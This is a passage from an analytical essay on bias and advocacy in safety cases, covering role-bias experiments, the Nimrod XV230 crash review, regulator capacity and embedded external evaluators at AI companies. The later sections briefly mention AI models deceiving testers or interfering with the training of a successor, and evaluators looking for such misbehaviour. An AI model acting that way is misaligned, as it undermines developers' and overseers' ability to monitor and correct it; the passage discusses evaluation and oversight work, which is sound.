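A stated hypothesis can mislead even people who have no side to argue and no stake in the outcome, as Wason's students showed with their number rules. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky that more closely resembles an investigation. Participants questioned suspects about a staged theft of $100, after learning either that 80% of suspects were guilty or that 20% were. Those who expected guilt were more likely to find it. Anyone who knows that 80% of suspects are guilty should convict more often, so this isn't necessarily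 a bias. But people who later heard recordings of the interviews judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the questioner had expected guilt, and 30% when the questioner had expected innocence. The difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but if it is real, the questioners' expectations changed the evidence that the interviews produced.

A cleaner comparison would pay two groups equally and give them the same claim, then ask one group to argue for it and the other to find out whether it is true. Without such an experiment, we can say that a role is enough to bias people, but we can't say how much of a safety case author's bias comes from the role and how much from the wording of the claim.

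### Why arguing could change the person who argues

The simplest mechanism is that people think of more reasons for their own side and then fail to correct for the imbalance. On average, the debaters came up with almost one more argument for their side than against it. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the effect on the debaters' factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on their confidence.

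Suppose there are eight equally weighty considerations about whether the invented pump is accurate, four on each side. Each one in favour doubles the odds that it is accurate, and each one against halves them. An engineer who starts at even odds and thinks of all eight will stay at 50%. An engineer who has to argue for the pump may think of all four in favour but only two against. The two extra considerations in favour then raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. This engineer has weighed each of these six considerations correctly, and would have to remember how lopsided the search was to see that 80% is too high.

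The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to help people convince others and avoid being misled by them. A speaker who wants to convince others has little use for objections, which the listeners will supply anyway, but a listener gains by examining other people's arguments carefully. The theory therefore predicts that people will produce one-sided arguments but will judge other people's arguments better than their own. On this view, one-sidedness does little harm in a group whose members disagree and much more when a person reasons alone.

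If the theory is right, it supports the defence of advocacy, because engineers would be better at criticising a colleague's safety case than their own. But the debaters listened to opposing arguments for an hour and hardly changed their minds. They were trying to win, though, so people who want to agree on the truth might do better. The judges of the online debates, who had no side, were slightly more likely than the debaters to win the prize for accuracy.

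The main criticism of the theory is that reasoning also helps people who aren't trying to persuade anybody. A person planning a journey alone benefits from noticing what could go wrong, so reasoning could have evolved for that purpose too. One-sided search might then come from a general habit unrelated to argument, such as the positive test strategy of Klayman and Ha. Experiments on today's adults can't easily settle what reasoning evolved for. The case that safety arguments bias their authors doesn't depend on settling that question, because the experiments show the bias whatever its origin.

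Von Hippel and Trivers propose instead that people deceive themselves because they are more persuasive when they believe what they say. Debaters whose earlier beliefs matched their assigned side did score slightly higher, though the difference was only marginally significant. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* reports stronger evidence from the intelligence test experiment, in which extra confidence made people more convincing.

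### From an hour's argument to years on one system

The participants in these experiments were students, debaters, auditors, lawyers and members of the public. They argued for minutes or weeks about something they would soon forget, whereas an engineer may spend five years working on the same pump.

More time in a role does not seem to weaken the bias, though the evidence covers a few weeks at most. Some of Spamann's students had their role for five days and others for about half an hour, and the two groups were about equally biased. Spamann also cites Eigen and Listokin, who found a similar bias in law students after a median of more than 30 hours on a case.

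Studies of working professionals cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports a self-serving bias among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. A survey asked both sides which other school districts were comparable to their own, a judgment much like the pump company's choice of "representative" tubing. But as Autor points out, negotiators may answer such a survey strategically.

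Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study of financial advisers who privately invested in the same underperforming funds that they earned commissions for selling. Their willingness to risk their own money suggests that they believed in the funds, but some may have chosen to sell them because they already held that belief.

Experience may help a little. The more experienced debaters showed about half as much bias in their factual beliefs, but no less in their confidence that their side would win. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a study of about 2,000 Californian civil trials, in which lawyers with more years in practice made errors in settlement decisions just as often as those with fewer. It also reports that listing the weaknesses of a case, which had worked well with business students, failed to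 reduce overconfidence in practising lawyers working on real cases. The researchers who tried it suggested that people more invested in the outcome may resist more.

Unlike the people in these studies, engineers can test the pump. The experimenters chose lawsuits, accounting problems and debating topics on which reasonable people could disagree. Being assigned a role is unlikely to make anyone miscount three late alarms. White's train door case also shows that clear evidence can defeat the claim an author set out to support.

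Arguing for a conclusion should therefore affect belief most where the evidence is ambiguous. If one pump in twenty over-delivers and the tubing may have been badly seated, an engineer who has spent months arguing that the pump is accurate will more easily believe that the set-up was at fault. The experiments are weaker evidence about which tests engineers choose to run, because most participants received a finished file and could not look for new facts.

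Engineers also have some reason for confidence that debaters lack. Debaters know that their sides were drawn at random, so the assignment carries no information about who is right. But a company usually seeks approval for a pump because its staff think the pump works, so an engineer asked to show that it is safe can reasonably take the request as weak evidence that it is. To measure the bias alone, researchers would have to assign sides at random. They could have some engineers at a company argue for a claim and others argue against it, then pay both groups for correctly predicting the results of a test that nobody had yet run.

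### How a company's incentives can produce sincere bias

These findings support a mixed explanation of one-sided safety cases, in which the company's incentive is the ultimate cause but nobody hides anything. The company needs approval, so it asks its engineers to show that the system is safe. The engineers look for reasons to think it is, find more of these than reasons against, and don't correct for having looked mainly for supporting reasons. They come to believe the system is safe and write a one-sided case in good faith.

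Engineers could come to believe their own safety case without wanting approval. Engel and Glockner (2012), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, studied people who drafted arguments for one side of a criminal case. Their bias toward that side remained after they gave up the role and no longer had a reason to favour it, and an offer of €100 for an accurate prediction did not remove it. Spamann therefore avoids the term "motivated reasoning" and suggests that people adjust their view of each piece of evidence until everything fits together. The pump engineer's belief that the pump is safe could similarly outlast the launch and influence how they read the first complaints from hospitals.

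A company can also get sincere advocates by selecting people who already believe the conclusion. Some engineers who know the pump trust it more than others do, and a manager who wants a persuasive safety case has reason to give the job to one of the optimists. Spamann notes that studies of real lawyers have the same problem, because lawyers partly choose which side to work for. Selection and self-persuasion would produce the same document, and both begin with the company's need for approval.

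Private records can help distinguish the mixed explanation from simple advocacy, because a sincere author's records should match the submission, except for results the author has explained away. As far as Hobbs's account goes, QNX's early safety cases fit the mixed explanation, but the Hamaoka submissions do not.

Still, people can sincerely believe a claim and dishonestly support it. A pump engineer who knowingly leaves out the three late alarms is an advocate, but might have included them if two years of arguing that the alarm works had not convinced the engineer that it does. The experiments did not test whether conviction makes people more willing to hide evidence, because they measured only beliefs. If it does, bias and advocacy reinforce each other, and a threat of punishment will work poorly on authors who think they have nothing important to conceal.

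## What the Nimrod record shows about its authors

People who blame bias and people who blame advocacy both cite the safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of the Royal Air Force (RAF). One Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all fourteen people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, spent nearly two years investigating for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Hawkins points out that Leveson's criticisms of safety cases echo Haddon-Cave's. But Haddon-Cave found that a company had deliberately misled its customer, which an honest author's bias cannot explain.

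### The fire and the hot-air duct

Eleven minutes after XV230 refuelled in mid-air, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar and sent a Mayday. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

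A duct had ignited the fuel. It carried hot air from one engine to another so the crew could shut an engine down in flight and restart it. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) explains in a briefing that the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay where fuel could collect. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the crew could not get into that part of the aircraft and that it had no fire protection.

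Manufacturers had created the danger in stages. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, dates these stages to about 1969 (the duct), about 1979 (an extra cooling system connected to the duct) and about 1989 (permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment). Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source.

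### Who wrote the safety case

New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001, took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The aircraft had been in service for over thirty years, so the authors were assessing a finished design.

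BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed the aircraft in service, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

Unlike the invented pump company, which overlooked allergies, the authors had identified the fatal hazard, listing the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct as Hazard H73. But BAE had not assessed it properly. H73 was still "Open", meaning unresolved, and "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated the risk. In all, BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and these groups overlapped.

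The project team later rated hazard H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. In his view, preparing the case with proper skill and care would have revealed the danger and prevented the crash.

### The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave wrote that a "widespread assumption" had fatally undermined the Nimrod safety case. Those involved thought the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and they came to treat the safety case as paperwork. According to Human Factors 101, the review described documentary "archaeology", a search through old records to show that the aircraft was safe rather than to find gaps. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) wrote that one cause of the accident was that people had come to regard fuel leaks as normal.

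All this fits confirmation bias well. People who already believed the conclusion looked for support and discounted warnings. In November 2004, while the project team was still working on the safety case, the duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had carried the permanent refuelling equipment for only about fifteen years. As an invented example, suppose a flaw in the modified design would cause a fire that destroyed one aircraft in the fleet every fifty years on average. The fleet would still have about a 74% chance of going fifteen years without such a fire. An engineer who was 80% confident that the design had no such flaw should have become only about 84% confident after fifteen years without one.

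But this doesn't quite support Leveson's argument about the task of arguing for safety, because the engineers' belief that the Nimrod was safe came from its flying record and predated the safety case. They would have brought the same belief to a checklist under prescriptive rules.

Haddon-Cave came closer to her position in his advice to future authors. He warned that people who use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can fall into assuming that the aircraft is safe and then looking for evidence to support that conclusion instead of analysing the risks. Aerossurance lists the faults he saw in "a significant proportion" of the Ministry's safety cases. Some were self-fulfilling prophecies that confirmed safety without finding risks. Others came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft and produced "outsized GSN charts" in back offices.

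Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, again cautioned nuclear engineers against assuming safety in advance. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, also has a chapter on such traps. But his warning is an experienced lawyer's judgement. He did not compare authors who used GSN with authors who didn't, so we can't tell whether the notation made anyone at BAE or the Ministry less likely to examine the duct.

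### What BAE Systems did not tell its customer

BAE presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the misleading impression that the task was properly completed and could be signed off, and it "deliberately did not disclose" the scale of the hazards it had left open and unclassified. For many of these hazards, it had only vaguely recommended "further work".

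Haddon-Cave also described a motive. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes his criticism of BAE's chief airworthiness engineer, who hoped the project would raise his own standing and bring the company new business. Haddon-Cave wrote that what mattered was "producing an impressive-looking set of reports on time".

This differs from the usual account of advocacy, in which a company needs approval before it can sell anything. The Nimrod was already flying. BAE needed its customer to accept the reports, and it hid unfinished work. The pump company would be doing something similar if it told the regulator that its alarm tests were complete when it had never run the nutrient series. Hiding unfinished work is still strategic advocacy, because many unassessed hazards are a good reason to doubt that anybody knows whether the aircraft is safe. But any contractor who is running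 late has the same motive, whether or not the job involves a safety claim.

BAE does not seem to have hidden the gaps very thoroughly. Haddon-Cave criticised the project team for not reading the company's reports carefully, which suggests a careful reader could have found many of the open hazards. Unlike the buyers in the economists' models of disclosure, the customer apparently had much of the bad news in writing but believed what it was told at the meetings.

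Haddon-Cave thought that the chief airworthiness engineer was willing to "draw a veil" over the gaps partly because he, too, assumed that the aircraft was safe. If so, sincere belief made concealment easier. The experiments on advocacy did not test this possibility. But Haddon-Cave was inferring the engineer's motives, and the engineer disputed some of the account. He said that he had kept only a "top level" eye on the project, which Haddon-Cave rejected, finding him "very much hands-on".

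### Inexperience, missing records and lack of time

Some of the failures can be explained without cognitive bias or strategic advocacy. The Ministry officer who was supposed to manage the safety case delegated it entirely to a civilian safety manager, who was too inexperienced for the job and had little supervision. The safety manager assessed hazards in a "slapdash" way, later realised that he had overlooked important matters, and did not tell his superiors. The Independent reports that Haddon-Cave considered this cover-up the manager's most serious failing. It was deliberate, but the manager seems to have been hiding his own mistakes, which is hard to call advocacy for the aircraft.

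The Nimrod project team's leaders were overstretched. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, chapter 13 of Haddon-Cave's review, describes a Ministry logistics organisation that had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. Meanwhile, the project team had to support operations in Afghanistan and Iraq and keep the old aircraft flying longer than planned because the replacement was late. The team's leader told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" after the Ministry removed a layer of airworthiness management above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained why the leader and a colleague neglected the safety case, but did not excuse it.

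The Ministry also lacked the data most informative about H73. Nobody had monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed the history of duct failures.

In 1998, an RAF review team warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod fleet. At a meeting that September, officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Critics of Haddon-Cave think the problems began even earlier. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a partisan web page, objects that he ignored evidence of previous systemic failures.

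Overwork and inexperience can cause errors in a safety case, but a careless engineer should sometimes overstate the danger, for example by rating a harmless hazard as catastrophic. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod case "riddled with errors". A researcher could count how many of those errors made the aircraft look safer and how many made it look more dangerous. If nearly all of them made it look safer, random carelessness would be a poor explanation.

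Carelessness favours a finding of safety if people treat unassessed hazards as acceptable. The Nimrods kept flying while BAE's hazards remained open. If the rules had grounded the fleet until every hazard had been assessed, the same lack of time would have kept it on the ground.

### QinetiQ's sign-off

QinetiQ was supposed to check BAE's work independently. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions at such meetings. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that this breached the relevant regulations and standards, and he called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

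The arrangement resembled in one respect the kind of review that could make a one-sided safety case harmless, because QinetiQ was a separate company from the author. QinetiQ could also have asked for the reports and refused to sign until it had read them.

Nobody had clearly given QinetiQ the job of arguing against the safety case. According to The Independent, Haddon-Cave described QinetiQ's proper role as the independent "conscience" of the Ministry. He found that QinetiQ had never clarified that role. The project team had also failed to appoint an independent safety adviser properly to audit the case. Nothing in Haddon-Cave's summary suggests that QinetiQ would have gained by finding a problem, and awkward questions would have delayed a customer that wanted the work finished.

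The Nimrod case is a poor test of adversarial review because nobody carried one out. It does show that a reviewer can have the title of independent adviser without doing the work. The Ministry's team was still reassured by the arrangement, and Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had "outsourced its thinking".

Leveson's worry about biased reviewers doesn't quite apply to QinetiQ, because nobody there read the reports, so they couldn't have misjudged the contents. The belief that the Nimrod was safe may explain why they didn't read them, but ordinary laxity would explain it equally well.

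### How the companies responded

The day after the review came out, BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) acknowledged "a number of failings in our application of our internal processes and procedures", accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. BAE admitted to poor work but not to deception. Three weeks later, the company's chairman dismissed the review's conclusions, according to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). Haddon-Cave had already written that BAE had been "a company in denial" throughout his review, in a passage quoted in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

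Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records that BAE also told reporters "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". This is true in a narrow sense, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it. But British and American accident investigators confirmed the RAF's main conclusions about the fire. Doubt about where the fuel came from also does not change how many hazards BAE had left open two years earlier.

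QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the Nimrod Review before responding in detail, and would seek to learn from everything in it. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009), the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the Ministry's mistakes.

BAE did not admit to misleading anyone, so the finding of deliberate concealment depends on Haddon-Cave's judgement of the witnesses and documents. His inquiry had no statutory powers, sat on Ministry premises and had some staff on loan from the Ministry. The London Review of Books nevertheless considered its independence beyond doubt, given its conclusions and its readiness to name the people it thought incompetent. Five of the ten people the inquiry criticised came from the Ministry.

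### What one crash can show

Haddon-Cave studied the Nimrod's safety case because an aircraft had crashed, and he knew that hazard H73 had destroyed it. In 2004, H73 was one of many hazards. The project team's leader told the coroner's inquest that people at a meeting that August had judged the risk improbable. He said they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known what they knew by the inquest, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

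Haddon-Cave was writing after the crash, and hindsight is a good reason to be cautious about his claim that competent authors would have prevented it. Hindsight matters much less for his finding that BAE had left 40% of the hazards open, because anybody could have counted the open hazards in 2004.

A more serious limitation is that safety cases followed by disasters are not a random sample. Suppose that 10 of every 100 safety cases conceal unfinished work and the other 90 are honest but one-sided. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second lead to a fatal accident, we would expect 0.5 accidents from the first and 0.9 from the second. Investigators would then find concealment behind about 36% of accidents, although only 10% of safety cases involved it. Concealment may also be easier to discover afterwards than honest one-sidedness, since people remember what someone told them at a meeting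 but may never notice a question that nobody asked.

The Nimrod case can therefore show that bias and advocacy both occur, even in the same project, but not how common either is. Haddon-Cave's remark about "a significant proportion" of the Ministry's safety cases extends his criticism beyond one aircraft, but is too vague to give a rate.

### Findings that fit only one explanation

Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately withheld the number of open hazards at the handover meetings. This is the one finding that only advocacy explains. Motivated reasoning might convince engineers that the hazards were harmless, but it would not lead them to hide the number on purpose. If Haddon-Cave was wrong about the intention, the silence could have been carelessness, and no finding in the record would point to advocacy alone.

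No finding fits only the cognitive explanation. The assumption that the Nimrod was safe comes closest, because it was widespread and advocates don't need to believe what they argue. But the people involved also had reasons to want it to be true. The RAF needed the aircraft over Afghanistan and Iraq, and the Ministry was trying to save money.

The Ministry's rating of H73 as tolerable is hard to explain as advocacy, since RAF crews would die if it was wrong and Haddon-Cave did not accuse the project team of knowing that it was. Bias or haste could have produced the rating, which was also the final decision that left the hazard uncorrected. BAE had obscured how much work remained, but the project team later rated the outstanding hazards, including H73. If BAE had given an honest count, the team might have been alarmed enough to examine the duct, or it might have given H73 the same rating because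 it was overworked and still sure that the Nimrod was safe.

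## Whether reviewers can supply the missing opposition

The Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but the adviser signed off the work without reading it. Defenders of one-sided safety cases can fairly reply that a proper review would have gone differently, but their defence then depends on how often reviews are proper. A proper review needs someone to argue against the safety case who can see what the author left out, knows what to look for, is independent of the author, and has the power to refuse approval.

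### How much review a regulator can afford

In the 2014 mailing-list discussion, Leveson doubted that American regulators could do this work. She complained that everyone was ignoring how hard it was to find regulators who could evaluate an argument at all, and ignoring that the government would never pay for enough of them. Rena Steinzor, a law professor, had also argued in 2011 against importing safety cases for American offshore drilling.

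Judging an argument takes more skill than checking compliance with a rule. If a rule requires the invented pump company to test its pump at 1 millilitre an hour, an inspector only has to check that the company did so. An inspector reviewing a safety case has to understand pumps to decide whether tests at three other rates are enough.

Leveson gave no staffing figures, but Chambers's underground railway project, which employed 50 people for three years (150 person-years), gives some idea of the scale. If a regulator had assigned two engineers to the safety case for three months, they would have spent half a person-year, one three-hundredth of the developer's effort. Reviewers don't have to repeat the developer's work, but with so little time they have to guess where the weak points are.

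Chambers thought that a regulator was highly unlikely to find a problem hidden in the details, and should look for gross departures from good practice instead. He gave examples of checks that would have needed little money. People had written books about the danger of a tsunami flooding backup generators before it happened at Fukushima. A regulator could have asked the companies behind Deepwater Horizon why they had no recovery plan in case a pipe and a valve failed together on the seabed. Such questions look more obvious after an accident. Still, a small team that asked about well-known dangers could probably catch some serious omissions, though not three late alarms in a series of tests that the company never mentioned.

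Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has its own laboratory, where staff reproduce major explosions and test tankers and railway vehicles to destruction. Martyn Thomas, then a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Laboratory, described this work in the same discussion as Leveson. He called the UK unusual in having both safety-case regulation and a regulator with its own research establishment. A regulator with a laboratory can go beyond questioning a safety case's author and run tests that the author didn't run.

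Thomas helped govern the laboratory, so he had reason to praise it. He did not report how often its staff tested claims from a safety case under review. He mentioned that foreign governments were interested in the British system because of the country's good safety record, but Leveson replied that this record was at least a century older than safety cases. If so, it can't show that British reviewers are good at finding what authors leave out.

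The number of safety cases a regulator refuses can also be a misleading measure of how well it opposes companies. Suppose two regulators each receive 100 safety cases, 20 of which have a serious gap. The first finds 15 of the gaps, persuades 14 companies to close theirs, and refuses the other case. The second finds one gap and refuses that case. Both have refused 1% of cases, but the first has let five serious gaps through and the second has let through 19. A more informative measure would be how often a company changed a design, ran a new test or narrowed a claim because a reviewer asked. Such figures from the British and Australian offshore regulators would be a fair test of Wilkinson's confidence in those regulators.

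### Reviewers who arrive at the end

Bloomfield and Rushby's observation that outside reviewers come only occasionally, and mostly late in a project, applies especially to artificial intelligence. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before the developer released it, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

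Apollo thinks such testing misses some of the worst dangers. Developers use their models internally long before release, and a model could already do harm then, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A tester who receives only the model can't examine those procedures.

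The safety case can also come too late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique led by researchers at the University of York, finds that most work on safety cases for advanced AI treats them as a justification for release, written once development is over. In effect, the developer argues that the model is safe because nobody could find anything wrong with it. The critique contrasts this with aerospace, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and not just because it didn't crash in tests. It warns that AI developers could produce "paper safety", documents that only confirm what their authors had already decided.

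If a developer writes its safety case only after training a model, even a reviewer who sees the first draft can no longer influence the training. The reviewer can still ask for more tests or a delay.

### Starting from the author's argument

A reviewer who starts early and is well funded may still be biased. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. They urge reviewers and users of assurance cases, as well as their writers, to treat an argument as a source of doubts.

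The author's argument can bias even a reviewer who has no wish to approve the system, because the reviewer takes their questions from it. A reviewer of the pump case will ask whether the tests support Goal 2 and whether the alarm report supports Goal 3. These are good questions, but neither would prompt the reviewer to consider patients who are allergic to the tubing.

Suppose the author has a 50% chance of overlooking the allergy. A reviewer who draws up a separate list of hazards also has a 50% chance of overlooking it, so they both miss it 25% of the time. If the reviewer instead starts from the author's hazard log and notices a missing hazard only one time in ten, the allergy goes unnoticed 45% of the time. This review reduces the chance of missing the allergy by a tenth instead of half. These figures are invented, but they show how much a reviewer's value depends on thinking separately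 from the author.

Aviation offers some indirect evidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that a system met its specification and its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when people judged whether the safety requirements covered every hazard. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers had not dealt with the effects of a single sensor giving the flight-control software a false reading. So the industry seems to be good at checking whether a system does what its documents require, and worse at noticing what the documents leave out. Reviewers are not solely to blame for this, because the designers missed the same hazards, and a missing hazard may be harder for anyone to find than an unmet requirement.

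Even an author's candour can have this effect. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that the finished case include the doubts its authors have answered, so that an evaluator with the same doubts can see the answers. This saves time and makes the reasoning easier to check, but a reviewer who finds forty carefully answered doubts in the pump case may conclude that the engineers have thought of everything.

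Some critics would rather give reviewers evidence without a case built around it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* discusses Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, throughout development. Neither position establishes how much an argument changes what its readers notice.

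Researchers could measure this with an experiment like those Rae proposed in 2014. They would plant several gaps in a file of pump data, give the file to two groups of engineers, and show only one group the company's argument. They would pay both groups for each gap they found. If the argument directs attention, the engineers who read it should find more of the weak evidence for the stated claims but be less likely to notice the allergy. An argument could still be useful on balance, because a reader without one might waste days on tests that don't matter.

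### Assessors inside AI companies

Developers of the most capable AI models write their own risk assessments. They have begun to let outsiders check these assessments, most often METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. When METR (2025) reviewed an early risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it had access to internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a later report, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review.

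In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, gives the most detailed public account of an agreement with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research describes its own arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of its terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

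| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Much the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models and training checkpoints, with relevant data and records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
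| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |

METR has the broadest access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that METR's staff also received company hardware and a place to work. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that OpenAI's terms do not match Anthropic's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised they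 would.

All three teams can examine things that a tester of the finished product would never see. Apollo can study a model at several points in its training. METR has also agreed with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and METR chose the run together, but METR decides what to look for, which should make it less dependent on OpenAI's view of where the dangers are.

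Under an unusual restriction in Apollo's agreement, its staff may talk to OpenAI employees but cannot publish what they learn unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. At Hamaoka, colleagues knew that the documents for the regulator were wrong long before any outsider did. If an assessor heard something similar at OpenAI and the company refused to confirm it, Apollo would need independent proof to publish it. Without that proof, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

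### What METR could tell the public

METR published its first large assessment under the new arrangement on 5 November 2026. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because a company that improves its models faster has less time to find problems with them. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

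METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't infer much from them. In the economists' models, silence implies bad news because a company with good news would have disclosed it. Anthropic has a reason to hide useful research data from its competitors whether the data are reassuring or alarming, so readers can't tell from its silence which they are.

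The public cannot see the redacted evidence and has to rely on METR's reading of it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other readers might have interpreted it differently.

Redaction on this scale is avoidable. Early in 2026, METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

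METR's access did reveal a one-sided statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true overall figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

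The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how easily it could be wrong. Someone who read only the public version would not have known to ask about either. The omission is hard to classify as bias or advocacy. Anthropic knew about the uncertainty, but it gave the private version to a reviewer who was free to criticise it, which a company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to do. Confidentiality can make a document one-sided for the public even when the author is open with the reviewer.

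### Whether a bad review changes anything

A regulator who doubts the pump company's alarm can keep the pump off the market, but METR can only publish its doubts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, and the review did not oblige Anthropic to agree.

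Earlier reviews seem to have had some influence on what companies publish. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report twice and expected the company to update the public report along the lines its second review anticipated (METR, 2026). This is evidence that a report can change during review, but not that Anthropic changed its mind about the risk.

OpenAI's response to an earlier review was mixed. METR (2025) had made recommendations about how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. OpenAI published results for a version it had trained not to refuse requests, along with details of the training. But it did not publish clear criteria for when a model counts as having "High" capability, the category METR had asked about. It said it decided by "a holistic process". METR raised the matter again but could do no more. Without published criteria, an outsider can't say that a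 model has met them and that the company should have acted.

Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, so it could learn things about internal models that Transluce cannot publish. Whether this amounts to a power to refuse depends on what the committee does with an unfavorable report, and Transluce has not yet issued its first report.

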